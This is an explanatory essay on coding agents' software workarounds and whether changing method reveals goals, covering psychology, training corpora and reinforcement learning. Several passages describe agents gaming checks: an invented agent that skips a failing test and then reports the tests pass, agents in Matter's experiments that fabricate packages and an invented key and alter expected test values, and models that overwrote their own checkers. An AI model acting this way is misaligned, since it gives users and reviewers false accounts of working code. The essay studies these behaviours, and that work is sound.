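# Common software workarounds by coding agents and what they show about goals

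## Why changing method to reach the same end is taken as a sign of a goal

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading files, editing code, running commands and seeing the results until it is ready to report to the user. Programmers give such agents jobs like fixing a bug or getting a program to run on a new machine. When an agent meets an obstacle, it often uses a workaround, which is a change that gets past the obstacle without removing its cause. Human programmers often do the same. An agent that works around an obstacle looks very much as though it has a goal. Psychologists have treated changing method to reach the same end as a sign of purpose since at least 1890.

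### A failed import

In an invented example, a user has a short script that reads a file of sales records and prints twelve monthly totals. One test runs the script on a sample file and compares the totals with known values. The user asks the agent to make the tests pass. The first run stops at the line that imports the package for reading the file, because the machine cannot find it. The package is a dependency, meaning an outside package or service that a program needs to run.

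The agent reinstalls the package, but the import fails again because no version of it supports the machine's version of Python. The agent then rewrites the script to use another library, which installs but reads the dates differently, so the totals are wrong. Next it writes a mock, a stand-in that replaces a real dependency during a test. The mock gives the script a few made-up rows, and the import succeeds, but the totals are still wrong. The agent removes the mock, restores the original import and configures the test runner to continue past import errors, but the runner still counts the error. Finally, the agent adds a line that skips the test whenever the package is missing. The run now ends without failures, and the agent tells the user that the tests pass.

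On this machine the script works no better than it did at the start. If the project uses continuous integration (CI), a service that builds and tests a project automatically, usually whenever its code changes, that service may well show a pass too. A human reviewer who reads the agent's pull request, meaning its proposed set of changes, would have to notice one added line. (The reinstall is a slightly awkward member of the family. Had it worked, it might have been a plain repair.)

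Between the first error and the last message, the agent engaged in means-switching, which is trying a different method after the first is blocked, apparently for the same end.

Real runs contain long stretches in which an agent keeps changing method to reach the same end. Missing or conflicting dependencies are a common obstacle, accounting for 63.1% of the classified failures in *HerAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that set up software environments. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a project report from Uppsala University, Matter (2026) used small repositories whose tests needed a package that the agent had no legitimate way to obtain, for example because it sat on a company's private server. In almost every one of the first runs, with four different language models, the agents tried a normal install and, when that failed, wrote local stand-ins that let the tests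 run.

In a more elaborate case, Matter added a security check to an existing public project and withheld the secret key the check required. The agent searched for the key, tried to guess it, and then invented one. It wrote a replacement package that returned the invented key and changed the expected value in the test to match. The agent's instructions did not forbid any of these steps.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model (the scaffold, which Bolin calls the "harness") combines the user's request, instructions and a list of available tools into a text called the prompt. The model then produces either a final message or a request to run a tool, such as a shell command. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats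 until the model produces a message with no tool request. Each new prompt normally contains the whole of the old one, so when the agent in the example writes its mock, the prompt includes the first error, the failed reinstall and the wrong totals. The full record of a run, with the agent's stated reasoning, its commands and their outputs, is called the trajectory.

### James's criterion

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James looked for a way to tell which actions belonged to psychology. He contrasted iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never travel round the edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing stands between them, but if there is a wall, he soon climbs it or finds another way to reach her. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles and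 a frog at the bottom of a pail of water. Under an upturned jar, the bubbles stay lodged at the top, whereas the frog explores until it has gone back down and out under the rim.

William James describes what the frog and Romeo have in common as "the fixed end, the varying means". His criterion for the presence of mind is "the pursuance of future ends and the choice of means for their attainment". An agent that kept reinstalling the same package would be like the iron filings, which keep pressing against the card between them and the magnet. The agent in the example tried five methods in a row, so it seems more like Romeo, who finds another way to Juliet when a wall blocks him.

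James was trying to identify mentality, which involves much more than having a goal, but later writers kept his point about behaviour. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes two properties that the philosopher Ernest Nagel identified in goal-directed systems. Plasticity means that the system can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points, and persistence means that it stays on course despite disturbances. Neither requires a mind, and Nagel applied them to the way the body regulates the water in its blood.

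James knew that blind mechanism can produce useful results, such as the growth of plants and the digestion of food. He also noted that people button their clothes and play the piano while thinking of other things, though they once had to attend to every movement. The most telling case in his chapter involves a headless frog. When acid is put on its right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left. Pflüger and Lewes, whom James cites, saw purpose in this because they thought a reflex works like the trigger of a shotgun. The right trigger fires only the right barrel, and pulling it when that barrel is empty does not fire the left one. James reported the argument without endorsing it.

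A coding agent's change of method after a failure does not by itself show that it has a goal. When a reinstall fails, the scaffold adds the new error message to the prompt. That message may be what triggers the second method, rather than a goal that persists across both attempts.

### Three requirements instead of one

James's criterion concerns the middle of an action, when something gets in the way. *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (Barandiaran and Rama, 2025) also covers the beginning and the end. It sets three minimal requirements for genuinely goal-directed behaviour, and the running example meets some better than others.

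**Initiation** requires the behaviour to start in relation to the goal. A walker who happens on a fifty-euro note was not walking in order to find it, though they may then bend down in order to pick it up. In the example, the user's request sets the agent going. Barandiaran and Rama allow outside causes, but the request must shape the agent's first move. If the user had asked only for an explanation of the error message and the agent had reinstalled the package anyway, the error would explain the reinstall, and the request would have little to do with it.

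**Modulatory execution** requires the behaviour to adjust to disturbance while the goal stays the same. Small disturbances call for compensation, as when a walker leans into the wind or a coding agent corrects a mistyped package name. A real obstacle calls for another strategy, as when a walker takes a different street because the road is blocked, or an agent switches to a different library after a reinstall fails. This is James's criterion, here one of three requirements.

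Termination, or how the behaviour ends, is perhaps the most revealing part. On success, the agent should register that the goal is met and move on, for example by deleting leftover files and reporting to the user. Reinstalling the package after the test had passed would count against a goal. Barandiaran and Rama distinguish several outcomes after a failure. Blind repetition, such as running the same reinstall ten times and getting the same error, rules out a goal. Repetition with adjustments is compatible with a goal, and so is a substitute strategy if it takes account of how the previous one failed. The agent may also abandon the goal and adopt another that makes sense given the failure, such as telling the user what is missing.

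Blind repetition and abandonment are both harder to recognise in a coding agent. An agent may repeat a command late in a long session only because it has lost the record of the first attempt. Codex, as Bolin explains, replaces an overlong conversation with a condensed version. A final message is weak evidence that the agent has given up, since every turn of the agent loop ends in one, but its content is more informative. When Matter added a rule against stand-ins to the prompt, five of 24 runs ended with a report that the environment could not be set up, while 15 still ended in a stand-in and four ran out of steps.

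Barandiaran and Rama would not grant a coding agent a goal of its own in any case. On their view, real purposes arise from a living system's effort to keep itself going, and an artefact merely follows the purpose that a designer or user gives it. One can still use the three requirements to describe behaviour without accepting that thesis. But the requirements are dispositions, meaning they concern what the agent would do if the reinstall failed or if the tests passed early, and a single trajectory shows only one path through these possibilities.

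### When the detour is already in the training data

The detour made by James's frog impresses us because the frog found its way out of the jar by exploring, without having learned the solution from others. A language model, however, has learned from a great deal of public code and many forum posts in which programmers hit the same failed import and others replied. These replies often suggest reinstalling the package and, if that does not help, trying a different one. A model could therefore have learned both the individual fixes and the habit of moving from one to the next, so all five steps in the example might be recall.

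A change of method is stronger evidence of a goal when the new method is unfamiliar. Macfarlane, a student of the psychologist Edward Tolman, taught rats to swim through a maze for food, then put in a raised floor so that they had to wade. According to *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, the rats did as well as before after just one run, although wading takes quite different movements. They had evidently learned where the food was, not just a sequence of swimming movements. The result would have been much weaker evidence of this if the rats had already waded through that maze many times.

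Even an unrehearsed detour can look planned when it isn't. Portia spiders, which hunt other spiders, make long detours around obstacles and lose sight of the prey on the way. Okasha reports experiments showing that the spider follows a simple rule, choosing its direction at each moment by whether it sees horizontal lines.

It is also unclear which end stays fixed. It could be a working script, a passing test, a test run that shows no failures, or a message that closes the job. The reinstall and the new library would serve any of these, but skipping the test does not help produce a working script. If a single end explains all five moves, it must therefore be one of the less flattering ones, such as a test run that shows no failures. The alternative is that the agent gave up on the script halfway and kept a broader goal, such as finishing the task. Okasha concludes that, in general, behaviour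 heavily underdetermines the goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and denies that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively.

An agent's workaround can be explained as a recalled fix or a goal-directed choice. A recalled fix is one the agent produces because training linked it to the error or situation, whether or not it serves the end. A goal-directed choice is one the agent makes because it serves the end, and the agent would choose differently if that choice stopped serving the end or if the end changed.

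The second definition follows the distinction between goal-directed actions and habits in animal research. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, an action counts as goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of its consequences and the animal wants those consequences at the time. The standard test makes the reward less desirable and checks whether the animal still acts to get it. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants is acting out of habit. Disputes in the animal research also apply to coding agents. Okasha thinks requiring an animal to learn what causes what is too demanding, and Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that incomplete devaluation of the reward makes goal-directed actions look like habits. Researchers have also begun testing language model agents, for example in *A Behavioural and Representational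 Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026).

The same action can be both a recalled fix and a goal-directed choice. A programmer who sees a missing-package error types the install command out of habit, but would stop at once on hearing that the machine has no network connection, because the command would no longer serve the goal. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes how repeated actions become habits and may still achieve a goal that the person no longer has in mind.

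In infants, the memory of earlier actions can interfere with pursuing a goal. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and a child of eight to twelve months finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B in full view, but after a few seconds' delay the child reaches for A. The error is stronger the more often the toy has been at A. Barandiaran and Rama hold that the child is reaching for the toy, but the memory of earlier reaches directs the hand to the wrong place. Similarly, an agent that reinstalls a package which plainly has no version for its machine may be pursuing a goal but repeating a step that worked before.

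### Base rates and likelihood ratios

If recall and goals can both produce a workaround, it is useful to know how often each would do so. A base rate is how often a move occurs in a stated population, such as all commits (saved changes to a project) or all cases of a failing test. The rate can vary greatly with the population chosen. Skipping a test could be rare among all commits but common among programmers stuck on a failing test. The agent in the example should be compared with the stuck programmers.

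A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under another. An agent that aims to get the tests passing would very likely reinstall a missing package, but so would an agent that merely continues a familiar pattern. The ratio is therefore close to one, and the reinstall is very weak evidence for either explanation. A workaround that fits only this script, and that no programmer has ever posted, would have a much higher ratio in favour of a goal. Each of the five moves needs its own ratio, because programmers do not make them equally often or in the same circumstances.

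## How workarounds in public code reach a coding agent

An agent can recall a workaround only if it appeared in training. The last step in the invented example is a line that skips a test when a package is missing. Years ago, some developer hit the same kind of error and wrote a similar line. The line went into a code file, perhaps with a commit message explaining it. If a colleague reviewed the change, the pull request preserves their discussion. Someone else with the same error may have asked on a forum, got the line as an answer and pasted it into another project.

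Companies and research groups collect such texts into a corpus, a large body of text used to train language models. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the corpus, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve these predictions. If a certain fix often follows a certain error message in the corpus, a model that predicts well must give that fix a high probability after that message, even if nobody has labeled the fix as a workaround or explained its purpose.

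The model's developers then usually train it on trajectories, and after that by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. Either stage can make a fix far more or less common in an agent than it is in public code.

### What the corpora contain

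One of the best-documented corpora is The Stack v2, which the open research collaboration BigCode built for its StarCoder2 models. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* that the largest version of the training set has about 913 billion unique tokens, of which about 775 billion are source code in 619 programming languages. Pull requests add 19.5 billion tokens, issues (threads in which users report problems and developers reply) 11.1 billion, and the programming forum Stack Overflow 10.3 billion.

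Code outweighs those three sources by about 19 to 1, but a model probably learns more about workarounds from the conversations than that ratio suggests. A code file may contain the line that skips a test, but it rarely contains the error message that led the developer to write it. An issue thread or a forum question often has both, with the error near the top and the proposed fixes a few lines below.

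The layout of the forum text also matters. Lozhkov and colleagues kept only questions with at least three answers, put the answers in random order, and labeled each with its number of upvotes, marking the selected answer if there was one. A model trained on this text sees several fixes for one problem together, with some indication of which ones people liked. An agent needs something fairly close to this when its first fix has failed. The random order hides which fix people tend to try first, though the votes give a hint.

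*Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes another open corpus that draws on the same kind of source. It includes the public data dump of Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that Stack Overflow belongs to. The corpus also includes the comments under questions and answers, where readers can report that a fix did not work for them.

The cleaning rules also affect which workarounds stay in the training data. Lozhkov and colleagues started with roughly 300 million pull requests and kept 3.3 million. They dropped those opened by bots, those never approved or merged, and those with words such as "dependency" or "release" in the title. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) applies a similar title rule to 16.4 million pull requests. The rule is presumably meant to remove routine version updates, but it would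 also remove a pull request titled "Work around broken dependency", so changes of library or version may be rarer in this part of the corpus than in real projects.

Deduplication also distorts the counts. Lozhkov and colleagues kept one file from each group of near-identical files, so a configuration file that a thousand projects copied from one another may count only once. A workaround's frequency in a corpus is therefore a poor estimate of how common it is among developers, and vice versa.

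The code in The Stack v2 comes from the latest version of each project's main branch, so a workaround that a developer added and later removed appears only in the project's commits. *OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced CommitPack, a dataset of almost four terabytes of commits in 350 languages. It includes only commits that changed a single file. Adding a line that skips a test can be a single-file change, but replacing a library often means changing both the code and a separate list of dependencies, so many such commits would have been excluded.

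Muennighoff and colleagues also tested what a model learns from commits. They filtered CommitPack down to 742,273 commits with clear, instruction-like messages. About 20% of the Python commits were bug fixes. They trained the first StarCoder model on 5,000 of the filtered commits, mixed with ordinary chat dialogues. The share of deliberately broken Python functions that StarCoder repaired rose from 8.7% to 30.4%. Training on the dialogues alone gave a significantly lower score, so a few thousand examples of people changing code can strongly affect how a model changes code. The experiment measured real repairs, which had to pass unit tests, and did not look at workarounds.

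Several corpora from 2026 include more context with each code change. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) draws on pull requests from the 10,000 most-starred projects and on a second, larger set from Python projects. *OctoLong* (2026) includes issue reports and pull-request discussions from the Common Pile, an open collection. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) started with 590.7 million issues and pull requests, kept those that someone had commented on or otherwise acted on, and masked the code blocks so that the model learned only from what developers wrote around the code.

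In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA give a particularly detailed account of midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the final training of an agent. They point out that pull requests lack the errors and build output that an agent constantly reads, so they added build and CI logs, including a small set that pairs stretches of log with a diagnosis. They also built documents that give a file's initial state, its commits in chronological order, and its final state. These documents can show a workaround being added, kept for a dozen commits and then removed.

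| Source | Main material relevant to workarounds | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Lozhkov and colleagues | Code, issues, pull requests, forum answers | About 913 billion unique tokens |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Commits that change one file | Almost 4 terabytes |
| *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* | Pull requests with review comments | 16.4 million before filtering |
| *daVinci-Dev* | Pull requests in two sets, of 4 million and 6 million | 68.6 billion tokens |
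| *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* | Issue and pull-request text from GitHub, code masked | 108.1 million documents |
| *OctoLong* | Issue reports and pull-request discussions | About 2.3 million samples |
| Singhal and colleagues | Merged pull requests, commit histories, logs, trajectories | 12.1 million pull requests and over one million trajectories |

The companies behind the closed frontier models do not publish their training data. Lozhkov and colleagues criticized this in 2024, citing GPT-4 and Gemini, and added that several developers who release their models for download also withhold the data. The models behind the best-known agents were very probably trained on public code and forum posts, since open model projects use both widely. But outsiders cannot check whether a particular fix was in the training data, or how often it appeared.

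### Comments that admit a workaround

Programmers call a shortcut that saves time now but adds work later "technical debt", and researchers call it "self-admitted" when the developer acknowledges it in a code comment. When a model is trained on that code, its training data includes both the workaround and a plain-English description of it.

*Wait For It* (Maipradit, Treude and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Apache Camel, a Java project that depends on another project, Spring. A Camel developer had copied code from Spring. According to the comment above the copy, it can be deleted if a certain Spring method becomes open to modification or if the Spring developers resolve a bug, whose report the comment links to. Maipradit and colleagues call such comments "on-hold" because the developer is waiting for an event or a change elsewhere.

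Xavier, Ferreira and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond the Code*, found another in Microsoft's editor VS Code. It reads, "HACK: This can be removed once this is fixed upstream", followed by the number of the outside bug. ("Upstream" means in the project that supplies the dependency.)

Maipradit and colleagues sampled 335 commits across five projects, choosing ones that appeared to remove a comment admitting technical debt, and classified 286 comments. In 8% of the comments, developers explicitly called the solution temporary, and in another 5% they were waiting for something. The most common type, at 44%, noted that some functionality was missing. All the comments came from commits that removed or edited them, so the percentages may not hold for comments that remain in code. In 58% of cases the commit did not fix the problem the comment described, and developers often deleted the comment along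 with the surrounding code.

Many admissions of technical debt never appear in the code. Xavier and colleagues studied issues that developers had labelled as technical debt and later closed. They could find the pull request that closed the issue in 167 cases, and the deleted lines included a comment admitting debt in only 48 of those (29%). A corpus that contains code but no issue threads would miss most of these admissions. Many other workarounds aren't labelled anywhere, so the training data contains the workaround but no reason for it.

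On-hold comments, which state what a workaround is for and when it will stop being useful, complicate the question of goals. They contain roughly the information an agent would need to make a goal-directed choice, and a model might learn to use it. The model might equally learn only that hacks usually come with such comments. So if an agent adds a mock with a comment saying to remove it once the package is available, the comment alone is weak evidence that the agent would do so. The agent's behaviour after the package becomes available would be much better evidence.

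### Imitating expert runs

Public code mostly contains what developers kept, and seldom the commands they typed or the errors they saw along the way. Trajectories, which usually come from other models, include those commands and errors.

The trajectories that Singhal and colleagues used contain about 30 million tool calls and come from more than ten scaffolds, including Codex and Claude Code. To test their effect, the team trained one model on the full mixture and another on the same mixture without them, then gave both the same final training. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from public projects, the model without trajectories scored less than one percentage point above a model that had skipped midtraining. The model trained on the full mixture scored 3.0 points higher than the one without trajectories, although trajectories made up just a tenth of the mixture.

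These scores measure how many tasks a model solves, not how often it used a workaround. They do suggest that training on a lot of human code is not enough to make a good agent, and that the habits of a few earlier models may have an outsized influence on the next one.

*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) shows how the copying works. A strong model, the expert, attempts many bug fixes. The researchers test each attempt and discard any that fail a test. They then train a weaker model, the student, to produce the expert's next step given everything that came before it in the run.

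The tests check the result at the end of the run, but the student learns from every step the expert took. Suppose the expert reinstalls two packages, writes a quick stand-in for a third to try something out, and then fixes the bug properly. The run passes, and the student learns the reinstalls and the stand-in along with the fix. If the stand-in is still there at the end and the tests pass anyway, the student also learns to leave it there.

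Lauffer and colleagues found that some runs passed the tests but made the student model worse when it was trained on them. These runs contained long stretches in which the model read the same files over and over. The researchers therefore removed runs with the same action three times in a row, or with 20 or more file-reading commands in a row. A run that passed the tests by using a mock would get through both rules. Singhal and colleagues also filter for certain shortcuts, such as finding the official solution in the project's history or on the internet.

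Imitation has a further weakness called covariate shift. The student makes mistakes that the expert would not have made and soon reaches situations that appear in none of the expert's runs, which makes further mistakes more likely. To counter this, Lauffer and colleagues let the student begin each run, then handed the run to the expert at a random point within the first 30 turns. They trained only on the expert's part. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug, and the expert then found it, wrote a patch and tested it. Students trained this way solved 13% to 14% more tasks, in relative terms, than students trained by ordinary imitation.

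The mixed runs show what to do after an earlier attempt has failed. A student trained on them will probably change its method more readily when it is stuck, because it has read many runs that do so. Means-switching, James's sign of a goal, could then be a learned habit. But the student could also have learned to choose whatever gets the bug fixed. That would imitate the expert well too, since the expert's changes of method mostly served to fix the bug.

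### Whether reinforcement learning amplifies or creates

In reinforcement learning, the model tries different actions instead of copying an expert, and training strengthens whatever scored well. An example with invented numbers shows how much more common this can make a rare workaround. Suppose an agent faces many tasks like the one with the missing package, and its score depends only on whether the test run ends without failures. Reinstalling the package succeeds in one attempt out of ten, replacing the library succeeds in one out of five, and skipping the test always succeeds. After each round, the agent uses each method in proportion to its share of the successful attempts.

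| Method | Share at the start | Attempts that succeed | Share after one round | Share after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstall the package | 60% | 10% | 33% | 9% |
| Replace the library | 35% | 20% | 39% | 20% |
| Skip the test | 5% | 100% | 28% | 71% |

Real training moves in smaller steps, but the direction would be the same. The agent now skips tests more often than it uses any other method, though it rarely did so at the start, because skipping scored well. If it had never skipped a test at the start, there would have been no successful skips to reinforce, and the share would have stayed at zero. This dependence on existing behaviour is central to a dispute over whether reinforcement learning can produce new behaviour or only amplifies what earlier training supplied.

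Yue and colleagues argued for amplification in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, varying the number of tries per problem. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models solved more problems when given many. On this view, the training made good solutions more frequent but added no new ones, and it even lost a few.

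In a more controlled study, *Echo Chamber* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical texts with different solution styles, then applied reinforcement learning. The models tended to settle on one style from the mixture and largely stop using the others.

The main reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. *ProRL* (2025), a paper from NVIDIA, reports that after much longer reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks, a model solved some problems that the original model had failed in all of many attempts. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. An agent that combines three familiar steps in an order nobody has used before has produced something that was not in its corpus, although each step was.

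The dispute matters little for the five common workarounds. Public code has long contained skipped tests and mocks, so the amplifying account is enough to explain how an agent comes to use them often. It matters more for elaborate cases such as the invented secret key in Matter's experiment, where each of the agent's steps may have precedents but the whole combination is much less likely to.

On either view, it matters what the model has learned before reinforcement learning begins. Singhal and colleagues recorded how many tasks a model solved in at least one of several tries, because they regard this as a sign of how much it can still gain from reinforcement learning. After midtraining on 500 billion tokens, this figure rose on all four of their main benchmarks. The pull requests, logs and trajectories had apparently given the model more ways to succeed, which later training could strengthen.

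Training on text that describes a behaviour without demonstrating it can also change what a model does. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents that discussed a model's tendency to cheat its scoring system but contained no demonstrations of cheating. Models trained on documents claiming that the tendency existed became more likely to cheat, and in some coding tasks they overwrote the code meant to check their work. Standard further training removed the most severe behaviour. Forum posts complaining that agents skip tests might therefore have some effect on agents too, though the documents in this experiment were far more concentrated than anything in an ordinary corpus.

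### Finding a fix in the training data

When a training corpus is open, researchers can search it for a workaround. The search tool infini-gram (2024) indexes a corpus of trillions of tokens and counts how often any exact string occurs in it. OLMoTrace (2025) uses the same technique to find passages in a fully open OLMo model's answer that also occur word for word in its training data.

Exact search misses a copy in which someone has renamed a variable. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) addresses a related problem, benchmark tasks that have leaked into training data. The search covered the Python, Java and C/C++ files in the first StarCoder's training corpus, about 46 million of its 305 million files. An automated tool picked out pairs of files that looked like duplicates, and people then judged the pairs by hand. The same procedure could find near-copies of a workaround, but it would take a lot of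 human labour.

A match proves that the model could have learned the text from that corpus, but not that it produced the text because of that document. The command that reinstalls a popular package must occur in a vast number of documents, so a match there is almost no evidence that any particular one was the source. A long, unusual match is stronger evidence. If an agent's replacement package matched a forum answer down to an odd variable name, recall would be by far the better explanation of how the agent came to write that package, though not necessarily of why it did so at that moment.

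A failure to find a match is also hard to interpret. The agent may have combined pieces from several documents, or learned the fix from trajectories that the search did not cover. Even a fix that appears nowhere in training could be a small variation on one that does. Showing that a document mattered would require training a model without it and seeing what changes.

### Agents' own code in later corpora

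It is no longer safe to assume that a workaround in public code came from a person. In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, the largest site for public code, for traces of coding agents, such as instruction files written for an agent and commits that name an agent as co-author. They estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% of the projects had adopted coding agents by 21 February 2026. An earlier estimate, in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), was 15% to 19% in mid-October 2025.

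Adoption is much higher in newer projects. In a companion paper, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), the same team studied 12,794 projects created after 29 August 2025 and estimated that 72% to 76% had adopted coding agents. In 41% of the new projects that showed traces in their files, agents had assisted with more than a fifth of the commits. Users can switch the traces off, so the true figures may be higher.

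Adoption by a project says little about how much of its code comes from agents, since a single co-authored commit is enough to count. Pull requests give a better idea of the volume. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, counted 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects between January 2025 and April 2026, and found signs of an agent in 18,375 of them, or 16%. (They had chosen projects with at least ten pull requests of each kind, so the share across GitHub could be quite different.)

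The cleaning rules could still let much of this material into later corpora. Requiring that changes be merged would remove only a minority of it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) reports 9,428 pull requests by agents in 489 Python projects, of which developers had merged 7,293. A rule against bots would catch some of these. Devin, for instance, opens pull requests from an account with "bot" in its name. But Codex accounted for about three quarters of the merged pull requests, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues identified its work by branch name. A filter that checks only usernames could easily miss Codex's pull requests.

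Some model output enters training data without passing through GitHub. In experiments by Lauffer and colleagues, student models learned from an expert model's runs, including its detours. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens that mixes public code with synthetic data, including examples of code review and code rewriting.

The loop makes workarounds more common only if agents use them more often than the people whose code they learned from. Let *h* be the share of workarounds among human fixes, *a* the share among agents' fixes, and *s* the proportion of new fixes that come from agents. The share among all new fixes is (1 − *s*)*h* + *sa*. If people use a workaround in 10% of cases, agents use it in 30%, and agents write a quarter of the fixes, the result is 15%. If agents used it as often as people do, the share would stay at 10% however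 many fixes they wrote. Reinforcement learning with a poorly designed score could raise *a* well above *h*, as in the table of invented numbers, and the next model would then learn from code with a higher share of workarounds than the last model did. A better score, or reviewers who reject workarounds before anyone merges them, would have the opposite effect.

The loop also makes it harder to tell whether an agent is recalling a workaround or choosing it. Base rates for human developers should come from before 2025 where possible, because later public code mixes human and agent work. It is also riskier to assume a workaround is new because no programmer ever posted it. An agent may have improvised it in someone's project in 2025, and a model trained a year later could be recalling it.

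## Reinstalling packages and repairing the environment

The agent in the invented example began by reinstalling the missing package. Programmers often begin the same way, and sometimes the reinstall fixes the problem. A program depends on its environment (the operating system, language version, packages and settings), and a fault in the environment should be repaired there. But a reinstall can also be a workaround, for example when a forced install suppresses an error but leaves two packages incompatible.

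A series of different repairs looks more purposeful than a single reinstall, but programmers have a fairly standard series of them.

### Why installs fail

In *Gistable*, Horton and Parnin (2018) collected 10,259 short Python scripts shared on GitHub and ran each one in a bare environment. More than half stopped because Python could not import a package. Horton and Parnin then tried installing a package with the same name as the import. Where that failed, they asked 24 developers trained in this kind of work to build a working environment, and noted the first cause of each failure.

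The developers reported on 218 scripts. In 70 of them, the package had a different name from the import; beautifulsoup4, for example, is imported as bs4. In 23, the package needed other packages that were missing, and in 16 it needed a C library, which has to be installed separately on the operating system. Another 15 scripts needed an older version of a package because a later one had changed something they relied on. Python's installer, pip, failed with an error in 12 cases, possibly because large downloads timed out, and 24 scripts failed unpredictably, perhaps because of network or memory problems.

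Two other faults are familiar to most programmers. Two packages may need incompatible versions of a third. The installer may also reuse a damaged or outdated download from its cache, which can make the same install fail every time.

An install can also succeed and cause a failure much later. *HerAgent* describes an agent setting up DataHub, a large software project. At its seventh command, the agent installed version 17 of Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. The install worked, but that version had dropped an old hashing method that DataHub's web interface needed, and the error appeared only at the fourteenth command. An agent that repairs only the failing command is then working on the wrong step. Here, recovering one command at a time took another dozen commands of cleanup and retries.

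### How often public code fails to run

Only 24.4% of the scripts that Horton and Parnin collected ran as they found them. Installing the package with the same name as the import removed the import error in 46% of the scripts that had one, but only 24% of those scripts then ran to the end. The rest of the 46% hit some other error.

Studies of Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine runnable code with text and results, have found similar rates. Pimentel and colleagues studied 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub, of which 24.11% ran without an error and only about 4% gave the same results as before, according to *Characterising Bugs in Jupyter Platform* (2025). In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2022) tried to rerun 4,169 Python notebooks that came with a list of required packages. Installing the packages was usually not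 enough. Every listed package installed for 2,684 notebooks, but only 396 of those ran without errors and 245 reproduced the original results.

Code that fails in a bare environment, where coding agents often start, is not necessarily bad. Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar (2025), in *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?*, found that 81.5% of 42,546 popular notebooks failed when run unchanged, but classed only 21.3% as beyond repair. Most of the other failing notebooks lacked something the original author had, such as a package or a data file. Where a data file was missing, the researchers had a language model invent one in the right format. They counted this as a repair because they cared only whether the notebook ran, but a user who needed correct results would call it a workaround.

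### The usual ladder of fixes

When an install fails, programmers tend to start with the easiest fix and work up to the hardest. Each fix suits a different kind of fault.

| Fix | When it helps | What it cannot cure |
|---|---|---|
| Run the install again | A network fault interrupted it | Any fault that will still be there next time |
| Clear the cache | The installer keeps reusing a bad download | A wrong package name |
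| Remove and reinstall the package | Some of its files are missing or damaged | A conflict between versions |
| Pin a version, meaning ask for a particular one | The newest version dropped something the program uses | A missing system library |
| Build a fresh environment | Earlier installs left conflicting packages behind | A mistake in the project's own list of packages |

The developers in Horton and Parnin's study described how they worked through some of these steps. One installed Django, a package for building websites, and still got an import error. Switching to Python 3 did not help. The developer then read Django's release notes and learned that the missing component had gone out of use after version 1.4. Installing an older version solved the problem. Another developer fixed a memory error by turning off pip's cache.

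A third developer needed a kit for building Android apps and tried several ways of installing it. One failed because the files were no longer at the listed address, another because the disk was full, and the developer gave up after "a great deal of time". All three people had the same kind of goal, but the Django developer stopped to find out what was wrong, while the Android developer's account is mostly a list of alternatives that failed. This suggests that even people may try a series of different fixes without much diagnosis.

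The order in which an agent tries these fixes doesn't reveal much about its goals either, because the usual order is also a sensible one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a retry takes ten seconds and works one time in five, while a fresh environment takes ten minutes and works four times in five, independently of the retry. Trying the retry first takes 490 seconds on average (10 + 0.8 × 600), and starting with the fresh environment takes 602 (600 + 0.2 × 10). An agent that calculated the quickest route to a working program would begin with the retry, but so would an agent that had learned the usual order from forum answers, because the people who wrote them also wanted to save time.

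### When trying again is enough

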